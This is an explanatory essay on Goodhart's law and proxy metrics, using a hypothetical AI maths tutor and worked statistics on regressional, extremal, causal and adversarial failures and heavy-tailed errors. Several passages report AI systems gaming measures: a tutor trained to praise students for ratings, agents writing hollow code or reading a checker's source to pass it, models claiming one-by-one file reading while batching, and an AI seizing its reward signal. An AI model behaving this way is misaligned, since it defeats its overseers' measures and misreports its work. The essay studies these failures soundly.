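# When engagement, satisfaction and reported progress stop tracking task success

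## Latent task success and the measures that stand in for it

A proxy measure is a quantity that people record because they cannot easily observe the thing they care about. Schools measure test scores in place of learning, police forces measure the share of crimes solved in place of public safety, and companies that run websites or AI systems measure clicks, ratings and hours of use in place of whether the product helped anyone. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, give the example of YouTube, where Google used hours watched as a proxy for how happy viewers were with the videos.

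A proxy often works well enough while people only observe it. Problems start when people try to raise it, for example by paying staff according to it or training a machine-learning system to increase it. Economists and social scientists have described this since around 1970, usually as Goodhart's law. It matters a great deal for AI because, as Thomas and Uminsky point out, training a model consists of improving a numerical score, so the measure is a target from the start.

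### An AI tutor

A company that runs an AI tutor for school mathematics might record how many minutes a student spent in each session, what star rating the student left, and whether the student clicked a button that reads "I understand this now". The company wants students to be able to solve new problems of the same kind next month without a tutor, but it has no record of whether they can.

Latent task success, written G, is whether the system really accomplished its task, which here means whether the student learned. "Latent" means that the operator does not observe it directly. A proxy, written M, is a recorded quantity that the operator uses in place of G. The discrepancy, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), is the difference between them, so that

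M = G + ξ

The equation is true by definition, since ξ is just M minus G. To calculate it, M and G need a common scale. Let G be the percentage of ten new problems that a student solves a month later, and let M be the student's star rating, rescaled linearly so that one star is 0 and five stars is 100. A student who leaves four stars and later solves four of the ten problems has M = 75, G = 40 and ξ = 35. Every substantive claim about a proxy is a claim about how ξ behaves, such as whether it is larger for students who learned less, or whether it grows once the company starts trying to raise its ratings.

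Optimisation pressure is how strongly someone selects or trains outputs, policies or products for a high proxy score. The pressure is light if the company drafts two explanations and shows the student whichever one it expects to earn more stars. Choosing among a thousand drafts in the same way applies more pressure, and retraining the tutor every week on last week's ratings can apply more still, because the effects accumulate.

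### Correlation and AUC

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together along a straight line, with 0 for no such relation. From M = G + ξ it follows that

corr(M, G) = [Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)] / [sd(G) × sd(M)]

Here the variance (Var) and its square root, the standard deviation (sd), measure how widely a quantity spreads, and the covariance (Cov) measures whether two quantities move together. If the discrepancy is unrelated to how much a student learned, the covariance is zero and the formula simplifies to sd(G) / √(Var(G) + Var(ξ)). With a standard deviation of 12 points for G and 9 points for ξ, the correlation is 12/15, or 0.8. If the standard deviation of ξ rises to 35 points, the correlation drops to 12/37, or about 0.32.

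That formula does not include the average of ξ, so ratings that are 20 points too high for every student correlate with learning exactly as well as accurate ratings would, at least until some reach the five-star maximum.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", suits tasks that either succeed or fail. It is the chance that the proxy ranks a random success above a random failure, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the proxy does no better than chance. Suppose the company counts seven problems out of ten as success and checks six students. The three who succeeded gave 5, 4 and 3 stars, and the three who failed gave 4, 2 and 1. That makes nine pairs of one success and one failure. The five-star success outranks all three failures (3 points), the four-star success outranks two and ties with one (2.5 points), and the three-star success outranks two and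 loses to one (2 points). The total is 7.5 out of 9, an AUC of 0.83.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they increasingly set targets for the money supply. Each tended to choose the definition of money that had shown the most stable relation to national income. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that many of these relations had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the definitions the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that July, he remarked that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", and he says it rested on limited observation.

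*The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank of England paper, documents one such breakdown. Equations for the demand for M3, a broad measure of money that includes bank deposits, had fitted the earlier years quite well, but after 1971 they persistently predicted too little. The paper attributes this to reforms in 1971, not to cheating. The reforms led banks to bid competitively for large deposits, which made interest-bearing money more attractive to hold. The equations stopped working because they had been fitted to how people behaved under the old rules. The economist Robert Lucas soon gave this idea a more rigorous form, known as the Lucas critique.

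The American psychologist Donald Campbell described a similar idea slightly earlier, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives him priority. Campbell's law is that the more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more other people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity officials wanted to monitor. His example of a corrupted indicator came from Texarkana, where private contractors taught struggling pupils and earned fees based on gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. His example of a distorted activity was police work in departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more old burglaries, some of which he probably had not committed, so the pressure distorted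 sentencing as well as the statistics.

Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about the audit of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), and her wording closely follows that of Hoskin (1996) in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*. More recently, HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026) describes academics who optimise their teaching indicators and respond strategically to student satisfaction systems.

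These claims differ more than quoting them together suggests. Goodhart's predicts, in the notation above, that M and G will correlate less. Campbell adds that G itself may get worse, and he treats both effects as matters of degree, which fits the idea of optimisation pressure better than Strathern's categorical sentence does. Hers is probably too strong, because a measure that becomes a target under light pressure may remain quite a good measure. The claims also involve different mechanisms. Manheim contrasts Campbell's interest in participants who exploit a metric with Goodhart's interest in inferences that fail when the rules change, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several more kinds of failure.

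### Uninformative, biased and decoupled proxies

Suppose the company discovers that many students who gave five stars can't solve anything a month later. Goodhart's law would often be the wrong explanation for this.

Some proxies never carried any information about task success. If the next lesson stays locked until the student clicks "I understand this now", every student clicks. The click then can't distinguish students who understand from those who don't, and its AUC is 0.5 from the day the button is installed. Thomas and Uminsky retell a milder real case, in which a model predicted strokes from medical records. Accidental injuries and colonoscopies were among its best predictors. The records' billing codes for stroke were a poor proxy from the start, without anyone gaming them, because they depend on who has insurance and who goes to a doctor. The model had largely learned to pick out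 people who use a lot of health care.

Other proxies are biased but still rank cases correctly. Polite students may rate every session one star higher than they think it deserves. If so, a company would be badly wrong to conclude from a 4.5-star average that nearly everyone learned, but it could still use the ratings to find its weakest sessions.

In the strict sense, a proxy decouples when it carries information about latent task success but loses it as people optimise the proxy. Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns real correlations that depend on the arrangements in force when the data were collected, not spurious ones. In Steele's example, wedding ring sales predict births a year or so later because couples buy rings, marry and have children. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have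 children without marrying, and the correlation would collapse.

A proxy can start as a biased but useful measure and later become a goal in its own right. The American military in Vietnam adopted the "body count" because it was conservative and could be checked, even though it might understate enemy losses. According to Campbell, the military then began to rate battalions by it, and having bodies to count became a goal.

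The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. Recalibration will correct the polite ratings but won't fix the locked button. Easing the pressure may help a proxy that has become decoupled from task success, but not one that never carried information about it.

### Measuring before and after

To tell these conditions apart, the company has to measure how the proxy relates to verified outcomes before it optimises, and again afterwards on comparable cases. A verified outcome is a case in which someone has established task success through a verification channel, a source of evidence that does not pass through the party being measured. For the tutor, someone else could set ten new problems for a random sample of students a month later and mark their answers.

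If the AUC is near 0.5 both times, the proxy was uninformative all along. If it is high both times but ξ is large on average, the proxy is biased. If it starts high and then falls, the proxy has decoupled. Say the company trains the tutor on star ratings for some months and then checks six more students. The three who succeeded left 5, 5 and 4 stars, and so did the three who failed. The AUC has fallen from 0.83 to 0.5. The average rating has risen from 3.2 to 4.7, but half the students still succeed, as before. Ratings have bunched at the top, much as Strathern thought British degree results would, with an upper second distinguishing less well between students as more people came to expect it.

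Six students are too few to prove anything. Even with 50 successes and 50 failures, an AUC of about 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.045, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 could easily be due to chance.

A single comparison made after a measure becomes a target is also not enough to show that the measure has stopped tracking success. In England in the 2000s, when hospitals faced strict waiting-time targets, official figures showed that 90% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were, according to a study cited by Thomas and Uminsky. The 21-point gap could predate the targets, and national averages don't show whether the official figures still ranked better hospitals above worse ones.

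Evidence from American schools comes closer because it follows change over time. ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction* reports that gains on high-stakes tests do not appear to carry over to lower-stakes tests. It also discusses Brian Jacob's analysis of Chicago, where mathematics achievement rose by 0.30 standard deviations between 1993 and 2000. When scores rise on the high-stakes test but not on others, ξ has probably grown. The high-stakes test may still rank pupils as well as it did before, since coaching that raised every pupil's score equally would not change their order.

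The hardest requirement of the test to meet is that the cases be comparable. If the company signs up weaker schools while it retrains the tutor, it can't attribute a change in AUC to the retraining. The cases must also cover the same range. Manheim notes that height and basketball skill are correlated, but that among the very tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. Similarly, if the company checked all its sessions before retraining but only the top-rated ones afterward, it would see a weaker relation between ratings and task success even if neither the tutor nor the students had changed. Ratings are less useful within that narrow range, but the comparison isn't evidence that training changed them.

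Goodhart's observation includes a comparison group. He grants that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 might have disturbed every monetary relation, but he was struck that the targeted aggregates fared worst. This comparison has a weakness, because the banks had picked the aggregates that looked most stable up to that date. Anything picked for an exceptionally good record tends to do worse afterwards, since part of the record was luck. The tutor company will have the same problem if it tries twenty proxies on one sample and keeps the best. It should measure the chosen proxy again on fresh students before it starts to optimise. It would also do well to keep the old tutor running for a random share of students, to provide a comparison for the "after" measurement.

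### Whole systems and single sessions

A proxy can rank systems well and still be worthless for judging a single interaction. Suppose tutor A succeeds in 70 of 100 sessions and tutor B in 50 of 100, but students rate the tutor's manner, not their own learning. 70% of A's students give five stars whether or not they learned anything, as do 50% of B's. The share of five-star ratings then ranks the tutors correctly and even matches their success rates. Within each tutor's sessions, however, ratings predict success no better than chance (an AUC of exactly 0.5), and pooling all 200 sessions raises the AUC only to 0.52.

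Less extreme cases behave similarly, because averaging removes noise. If ξ varies by 35 points from one session to the next, its average over 2,500 independent sessions varies by only 0.7 points, so a difference of a few points between two tutors is easy to detect even though any single rating is nearly useless. Averaging does not remove the part of ξ that all of a tutor's sessions share. If tutor B starts to praise every student and every student adds a star in return, the ratings will rank B's own sessions as well as before, but B may overtake A without teaching any better.

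So the company has to validate a proxy at the level where it plans to optimize it. Average ratings may be a sound way to choose between two finished tutors, but training on each session's rating works only if students learn more in the sessions they rate higher. In the example of A and B they don't, so the training would reward a pleasant manner whether or not the student had learned.

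## Four ways a measure comes apart from its target

Training on star ratings can reward a tutor for its manner rather than its teaching, but a proxy can also fail in other ways. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that inflate those scores. In extremal Goodhart, the search for high scores leads to cases unlike those in which the proxy worked. In causal Goodhart, the operator's own intervention in the system breaks the link between proxy and target. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent pursuing its own goals breaks the link.

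Regressional and extremal failures can occur when someone only selects among existing cases, while causal failures occur only when someone intervenes to change how the cases come about. For example, the tutor company is selecting when it looks for lessons after which many students clicked "I understand this now", and intervening when it makes the button bigger.

### Regressional Goodhart and lucky ratings

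Suppose the company has a large archive of lessons, with one student's star rating for each, and wants to keep the best lessons. A rating depends partly on how much the lesson taught (G) and partly on luck, such as the student's mood that day (ξ). Let G and ξ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ratings M = G + ξ then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, and their correlation with G is 1/√2, about 0.71.

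Now the company keeps the top thousandth by rating. The top thousandth of a standard normal distribution averages 3.37, so these lessons average 3.37 × 1.41 = 4.76 on M. Because G and ξ vary equally, half of that is teaching and half is luck, and the lessons average only 2.38 on G. If the company could see G and choose by it directly, they would average 3.37. The same calculation works for lighter selection:

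| Lessons kept, by rating | Average M | Average G | Average G if chosen by G | Correlation of M and G among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top half | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Top tenth | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 | 0.38 |
| Top hundredth | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 | 0.30 |
| Top thousandth | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 | 0.25 |

Students gain at every step down the table, although the ratings become less useful for telling which of the remaining lessons is better. Lessons in the top thousandth have very similar ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.37, compared with 0.73 for their real quality. Most of them only just made the cutoff, so the ones that taught more tended to need less luck to reach it. G and ξ have a correlation of about −0.87 among the lessons kept, though they were unrelated in the full archive.

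Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, recommend a Bayes estimate, which combines the score with what is known about how G usually varies. Here the Bayes estimate of G is M/2. It corrects the company's expectation from 4.76 to 2.38, but the company still keeps the same lessons, because halving every score doesn't change their order.

With other kinds of noise, using a Bayes estimate can change the choice. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, G has a variance of 1 and M is off by exactly 10, up or down with equal probability. A lesson with M = 10.5 scores far higher than one with M = −8. But G is almost never as large as 10, so the first lesson almost certainly has G = 0.5 and the second G = 2, and the second has the higher Bayes estimate. Such estimates are often too hard to compute, however, and they are only as good as their assumptions about G and the noise.

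When the noise is normally distributed, better choices require better measurement. If the company averaged the ratings of two students whose luck was independent, the top thousandth would average 2.75 on G instead of 2.38. All of this assumes normal errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that errors with a longer tail can make optimisation counterproductive.

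### Extremal Goodhart and very long sessions

Suppose the company's records cover sessions of 10 to 30 minutes, and within that range students who stayed longer learned more. The company then keeps choosing the versions of the tutor that students use longest, until sessions last two hours. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can go wrong.

One way is model insufficiency, where the relation between measure and target stays the same but the company saw too little of it to learn its shape. Suppose that after a session of t minutes, the percentage of problems a student can solve a month later is 30 + 1.5t − t²/80. That gives about 44% after 10 minutes, 55% after 20 and 64% after 30. These points are so close to a straight line that the company would probably fit one, with a slope of one percentage point per minute. For an hour-long session the line predicts 94%, but the true figure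 is 75%. Beyond an hour, each extra minute lowers the percentage, and after two hours it is back to 30%, the same as with no session.

The other is a change of regime, where the relation between the measure and its target changes past some threshold. Two-hour sessions may mostly be browser tabs that students forgot to close, in which case their length has nothing to do with studying. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so that the same reading goes with much more damage than before.

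In both cases the proxy keeps rising while the target stalls or falls. This is worse than regressional Goodhart because light optimisation may give no warning, as when everything the company could check at 30 minutes looked fine.

The obvious remedy is to optimise less hard, and quantilization formalises this. The operator starts from a trusted distribution of options, such as lessons that human teachers wrote, for which the proxy's average error is at most c. They keep only the top fraction f by proxy score and pick one of those options at random. Even if all the error is in that fraction, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. If the average error is 2 percentage points, the proxy overstates learning by at most 20 points on average for a random pick from the top tenth. For the top hundredth, the bound is 200 points, which gives no protection on a scale from 0 to 100.

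Demski and Garrabrant like the idea but see problems with it. It is unclear where the trusted distribution comes from or how to estimate c. Lowering f also tends to improve visible performance until the system fails, so whoever sets f will be tempted to keep lowering it.

### Causal Goodhart and the "I understand" button

Suppose the button is now optional, so a click carries some information about whether the student learned. The company notices that students who click do better a month later and decides to get more clicks. Demski and Garrabrant compare this kind of mistake to carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Manheim and Garrabrant divide such mistakes by where in the causal chain the operator intervenes.

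Metric manipulation has the simplest diagram, with a single arrow into the click that the operator overrides. The company might record a click automatically at the end of every lesson, much as a teacher might change the grades in the register. Learning doesn't change, and the click no longer measures it.

An intermediary intervention changes something that lies between the target and the measure. Suppose learning makes students confident, and confident students click (learning → confidence → click). If the company has the tutor tell every student that they did brilliantly, confidence and clicks rise, but they no longer depend on learning because the praise now determines confidence.

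A shared-cause intervention is less of a failure. Attention affects both learning and clicks, which don't affect each other (learning ← attention → click). Suppose learning and the tendency to click each equal attention plus independent noise, where attention and both noise terms have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between learning and the tendency to click is then 0.5. If the company gets every student to full attention, say by having teachers collect phones, students may well learn more. But attention no longer differs between students, so the correlation drops to zero and choosing lessons by their clicks no longer improves learning.

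A mistaken causal diagram can also do harm when nobody intervenes. Suppose attention drives both learning and clicks, but the company believes that learning causes clicks directly. It may then use clicks to compare students within one uniformly attentive class, where clicks are almost unrelated to learning. Manheim and Garrabrant class this with extremal effects because the company has selected cases where the relationship fails.

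The remedy is to find out what the intervention would do, which past correlations can't show. Manheim describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so makes the number of questions part of the grade. Students then ask questions that get in the way of learning. Thinking about why the good students asked questions would have exposed the problem, and trying the rule in one class first would have exposed it more reliably. The company could likewise show the bigger button to a random half of students and test both halves a month later. It could also leave the button as it is and use clicks only to choose among existing lessons, which avoids the causal problem but not the regressional one.

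### Adversarial Goodhart and clicks that a system learns to elicit

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failures by whether the operator created the incentive. In adversarial misalignment, the incentive comes instead from an agent's own aims, and the agent knows how the operator will select and prepares for it. For example, a publisher might supply lessons to the tutor company and want them to advertise its textbooks. The publisher knows that the company keeps the lessons with the highest ratings, so it puts its advertising into the lessons with the best jokes. Jokes and advertising need not be connected across all the lessons the publisher could have written, but selecting by rating fills the company's catalogue with advertisements.

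In a cobra effect, the operator creates the incentive to game the measure. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, not considering that people might breed cobras to collect it. The same thing could happen with the AI tutor if the company trains it to earn clicks. Training might favour a tutor that asks a very easy question just before the button appears, or one that tells students they can leave as soon as they click.

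Manheim suggests several defences. Designers can imagine in advance how they would game a metric, keep it secret, vary it at random, use several at once, or choose it only after the work is done. But people find secret metrics unfair and trust them less, and they can't learn what an organisation wants from feedback it hides. Secrecy also does little to stop gaming by a system in training. If the company trains the tutor on clicks, training reinforces whatever behaviour gets them, even if nobody tells the tutor about the button. Using several measures works better if no single trick raises them all, but praise would probably raise both ratings and clicks.

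### Is regressional Goodhart really Goodhart's law?

The essay *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that if taller players are better on average all the way up the scale, selecting players by height does not make the measure collapse, because height is as imperfect a measure of basketball ability afterwards as it was before. The essay adds that correlations usually fall when the range narrows, but says this is probably not what the taxonomy was describing.

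The worked example supports this objection. Expected G is M/2 both for a lesson with an average rating and for one in the top thousandth, so each extra point of rating still predicts half a point more of G. A new random batch of lessons would have the same correlation as before, 0.71, so the before-and-after test would detect no decoupling.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy under optimisation, and the fall from 0.71 to 0.25 arguably fits that definition. Still, regressional Goodhart seems better treated as a permanent loss from using an imperfect proxy than as optimisation spoiling a good one. In the example, the company loses about 30% of the gain it would get by selecting directly on the goal, however hard it selects.

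### Telling the variants apart from data

A falling correlation is therefore weak evidence of trouble. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on reward hacking in legal-reasoning models, proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward over a sliding window of training. A value near 1 counts as healthy, and a drift towards 0 or below as Goodharting. By that standard, the lesson archive looks unhealthy in exactly the rows of the table where students gain most.

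The same paper's second diagnostic, the regret gap, handles this case better. It is the rise in average proxy reward minus a constant times the rise in average true reward, with the constant fitted during the first tenth of training. In the lesson example, average M always rises twice as fast as average G, so the constant would be 2 and the gap would correctly stay at zero. In an extremal failure, the gap would grow once learning stopped keeping pace.

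Neither diagnostic identifies a causal failure. In one example of such a failure, answer length may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but a system that selects for length then gets longer answers that are no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives this example and predicts that a causal failure would look much like a regressional one in its experiments.

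To separate the variants, the company has to vary the conditions and not just watch a curve:

- Regressional: a fresh, unselected sample shows the old relation between proxy and success.
- Extremal: the old relation still holds for sessions of 10 to 30 minutes and fails only beyond them.
- Causal: students randomly assigned the bigger button click more but learn no more.
- Adversarial: the measure that an agent earns from has stopped tracking success, while a similar measure that it doesn't earn from still works.

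These are tendencies, not proofs. An agent's trick may spill over into the second measure, for instance.

### One failure under several labels

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together, and all four can be found in the tutor. Suppose the company retrains on star ratings and the tutor begins to praise everyone. Some of the improvement in ratings is luck, which is regressional. The praise soon goes beyond anything in the old records, which is extremal. It raises confidence without raising learning, which is an intermediary intervention. If the trained tutor adjusts its praise to whatever raises its ratings, this also looks like a cobra effect. Demski and Garrabrant also find it hard to classify an AI system that seizes control of its own reward signal. They suggest that it might be extremal, since such behaviour is an outlier among ordinary actions, or causal, since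 intervening breaks the correlation between the signal and what its designers wanted, or perhaps a fifth type.

The adversarial category is troublesome partly because its label describes who does the damage, while the other labels describe how it happens. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* makes this criticism and also calls the category too broad. In a reply to the essay, Manheim accepts that the adversarial variant was the least clear of the four, and says that multi-agent failures are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, a complete diagnosis of the praising tutor would name both the mechanism of the failure and its source.

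Later work also doesn't always use the labels as originally defined. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) defines the regressional variant as a correlation that degrades under optimisation pressure, which would cover nearly all the other variants. It classes 2,243 recorded attempts in which AI agents wrote hollow code that merely passed a checker as extremal, but under the original definitions they could just as well be metric manipulation.

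*The Compliance Gap* (2026) uses "regressional" for yet another problem. It studies AI systems that promise to read files one at a time and then process them in a batch. Nine human raters who saw only the text could not reliably tell whether the files had been read one at a time or in a batch. The text carried little or no information about the behaviour, so it was a poor proxy from the start, rather than one that failed because lucky errors rose to the top of a ranking.

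A rival scheme from the research group Convergence Analysis, presented by Mateusz in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, handles that case more neatly. It treats every Goodhart failure as a mistake about which variables in a causal diagram affect which, what form the relation between them takes, or how the noise is distributed. These three mistakes correspond roughly to causal, extremal and regressional failures.

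The scheme then separately classifies mistakes by when they arose. The operator may have learned the wrong diagram, the world may have changed since, or the operator's own action may have made the diagram wrong. This second classification is more useful to the tutor company because it distinguishes a proxy that was always bad from one that optimisation ruined. The drawback is that the scheme is broad enough to include the old belief that planets move in circles, which doesn't seem to involve optimising anything.

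### Do the variants appear in order?

Demski and Garrabrant say that, "roughly speaking", the variants appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Regressional effects do come first, since any imperfect proxy has them, and they are present in the lesson archive even when the company keeps the top half.

The rest of the order is less certain. Causal failure depends more on the kind of action the operator takes than on how hard it optimises. One line of code that records an automatic click after every lesson makes the measure useless. Extremal failure depends on pressure, but also on how much of the range the operator has already seen. If the records cover only 10 to 30 minutes, even a modest push to an hour is enough to cause it. Adversarial failure can start before pressure builds up when people already know the metric and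 have a reason to game it, as Campbell's contractors in Texarkana did because they had a fee to earn from the start.

Demski and Garrabrant consider a narrower situation, in which a single search process grows more powerful. A weak search is unlikely to find a strategy that manipulates the proxy, while a strong search over a rich enough space is bound to find one. The order is more plausible in that situation, and the change since 2022 fits it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its models as too weak for adversarial effects to be expected, and warns that its results might not hold for stronger ones. By 2026, Belenky and colleagues had many cases to sort through in which agents read a checker's source code to extract the expected answers. However, the benchmark's creators had prompted those agents to look for exploits, so the cases show that current systems can do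 this, but not how much optimisation it takes before they do it unasked.

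## Why rare large errors decide how wide the gap grows

In the lesson archive, the top thousandth of lessons by rating taught far more than the average lesson, even though half of their score was luck. That result depended on the luck being normally distributed. If the same amount of luck had a distribution in which very large errors were more common, the top thousandth could be only a little better than lessons picked at random.

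### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its centre. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The normal distribution is light-tailed because this probability shrinks faster than any exponential. In a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, each doubling of x divides the probability by roughly the same factor.

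Suppose the tutor company ranks its lessons by minutes of use instead of stars, rescaled so that M = G + ξ as before. Minutes usually track learning closely, but occasionally a student leaves a lesson open over a weekend. Let the errors have the density 2 / [π(1 + ξ²)²], whose tails follow a power law. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, as with the normal luck in the archive, so the correlation between M and G is still 0.71. About 82% of these errors lie within one standard deviation of zero, compared with 68% of normal errors. But an error above 5 occurs about once in 620 lessons, compared with once in 3.5 million if the errors were normal.

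### What a score of 10 is evidence of

Suppose a lesson scores M = 10. G and ξ must add up to 10, and some splits are far more likely than others.

If G and ξ are both normal, each has a density proportional to e^(−x²/2) at a value x. The split G = 5, ξ = 5 has a density proportional to e^(−25), and the split G = 0, ξ = 10 has one proportional to e^(−50), so the even split is about 72 billion times as likely. A high score is equally good evidence of high success and of a large error, so expected G was always M/2 in the archive.

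With power-law errors, G is still normal, so G = 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than G = 0. But an error of 10 is only 15 times less likely than an error of 5. The split G = 0, ξ = 10 is therefore about 18,000 times as likely as the even split G = 5, ξ = 5.

The general formula, with φ for the density of G and p for the density of ξ, is

E[G | M = m] = ∫ g φ(g) p(m − g) dg / ∫ φ(g) p(m − g) dg

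The score m affects expected G only through the factor p(m − g). With power-law errors, this factor is 2.2 times as large for a good lesson (g = 1) as for a poor one (g = −1) at m = 10, and only 8% larger at m = 100. With normal errors, the ratio at m = 10 would be 485 million. As m grows, the power-law factor becomes nearly constant over the values that G usually takes, so it nearly cancels from the numerator and denominator of expected G, which approaches the plain average of G, 0. For large m, expected G is close to 4/m.

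| Score M | Expected G, normal errors | Expected G, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

Up to a score of 3, the power-law proxy does at least as well as the normal one and shows no sign of the decline that follows. If the company keeps the top tenth of lessons by minutes, they average 1.28 on G. The average peaks at 1.40 when it keeps about the top 4%, then falls to 1.22 for the top hundredth, 0.53 for the top thousandth and 0.24 for the top ten-thousandth.

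As with normal errors, selection doesn't change the relation between M and G. This proxy already tracked G poorly in its tail, and selection moved the company into that tail.

### Weak, strong and benign forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider the correlation between M and G among the fraction α of cases with the highest M, as α shrinks towards zero. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation approaches zero and strong if it becomes negative. They prove results for several distributions, mostly assuming that G and ξ are independent.

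With normal errors, the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly. With exponential errors, and G spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation is exactly zero above a certain cutoff, and average G stays constant there. An exponential error that exceeds a threshold does so by the same average amount whatever the threshold is, so raising the threshold gives no more information about G.

When errors follow a power law, lessons that pass exceed the cutoff by an average amount proportional to the error they needed. Worse lessons need larger errors, so among those that pass, G and the score are negatively correlated. Suppose the density of errors falls as ξ⁻⁴ and the cutoff is 10. A lesson with G = 0 needs an error of at least 10, and errors that large average 15, so its score averages 15. A lesson with G = 1 needs an error of at least 9, and errors that large average 13.5, so its score averages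 14.5. If G is bounded, its average among passing lessons rises at first as the cutoff increases, then falls back toward the average with no selection.

The outcome depends on how heavy the errors' tail is compared with G's. If both follow power laws and the errors have the thinner tail, the correlation between M and G among the top cases approaches 1, so M is an excellent guide to the very best cases.

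El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a drastic rule of thumb that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the ordinary correlation of M and G, can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the company could discard only about half its lessons, and it would need a correlation of 0.99995 to select the top 1% safely. This seems too strict as a general rule. It would forbid any selection by minutes of use, even though keeping the top 4% works best there. In one of their own examples, where G also follows a power law, the harm begins at about one case in four million, but the rule would put that point at one in 256.

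Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and redefine the forms. Their model section writes G = M + ξ, which reverses the sign of the discrepancy, although their proofs use M = G + ξ. In the latter notation, with "maximum" and "minimum" meaning the limits of what G can be (possibly infinite), the definitions are:

| Form | Corr(G, M given M > m) as m rises | E[G given M > m] as m rises |
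|---|---|---|
| None | Positive beyond some m | Approaches the maximum of G |
| Benign | Approaches 0 | Approaches the maximum of G |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | No condition | Approaches the minimum of G |

The 2025 definition of "strong" is much more demanding than the 2024 one. Minutes of use show the strong form under the 2024 definition, because the correlation among top lessons turns negative, but only the weak form under the 2025 definition, because average G returns to the middle of its range and not to the bottom. The rows also overlap, since with normal errors the correlation approaches zero but stays positive at every cutoff, which satisfies both of the first two definitions. Majka and El-Mhamdi class this case as benign.

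### Errors that depend on success

Dependence between success G and error ξ matters less when both are normally distributed. Let G have variance a, ξ have variance b and their covariance be c. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if a > b, the average G among lessons scoring above a high cutoff m is approximately m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which grows without limit as m rises. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the multiplier on m is 0.67 if the errors are unrelated to success, 0.60 if c = 0.5 and 1 if c = −0.5. Negative covariance raises the average because a lesson then needs a higher G to reach the same score.

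The condition a > b matters because, without it, harder selection can make lessons steadily worse. This happens with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, where the multiplier is −0.25. But M and G are then negatively correlated across the whole archive, so an ordinary sample of verified outcomes would be enough to reject the proxy, without tail theory.

Heavy tails are more dangerous when the errors depend on G. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, the cases with the lowest G have the largest errors, as if the students who learned least left their lessons open longest. The average of G then falls to its minimum as the cutoff rises. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because an error of a given size here implies an even lower G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already built an example in which average G falls without limit, although the errors have a mean of zero and the same variance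 at every level of G, so a company that checked only the mean and spread of its errors would miss the problem.

Even normally distributed errors can do this if their spread varies. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a scoring model picks one. They prove that if success is bounded and the errors are normal and spread most widely at one level of success, the selected answer's success approaches that level as N grows. If the errors spread most among bad answers, picking the top score eventually does worse than picking at random. In one simulation where this happened, the score still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

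### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers often train a language model to increase a score, which typically comes from a reward model that predicts human preferences. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, hoping that the score stays reliable when the trained model is close to the original. The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence, the sum over all outputs x of P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)], where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of x under the trained and original models, respectively.

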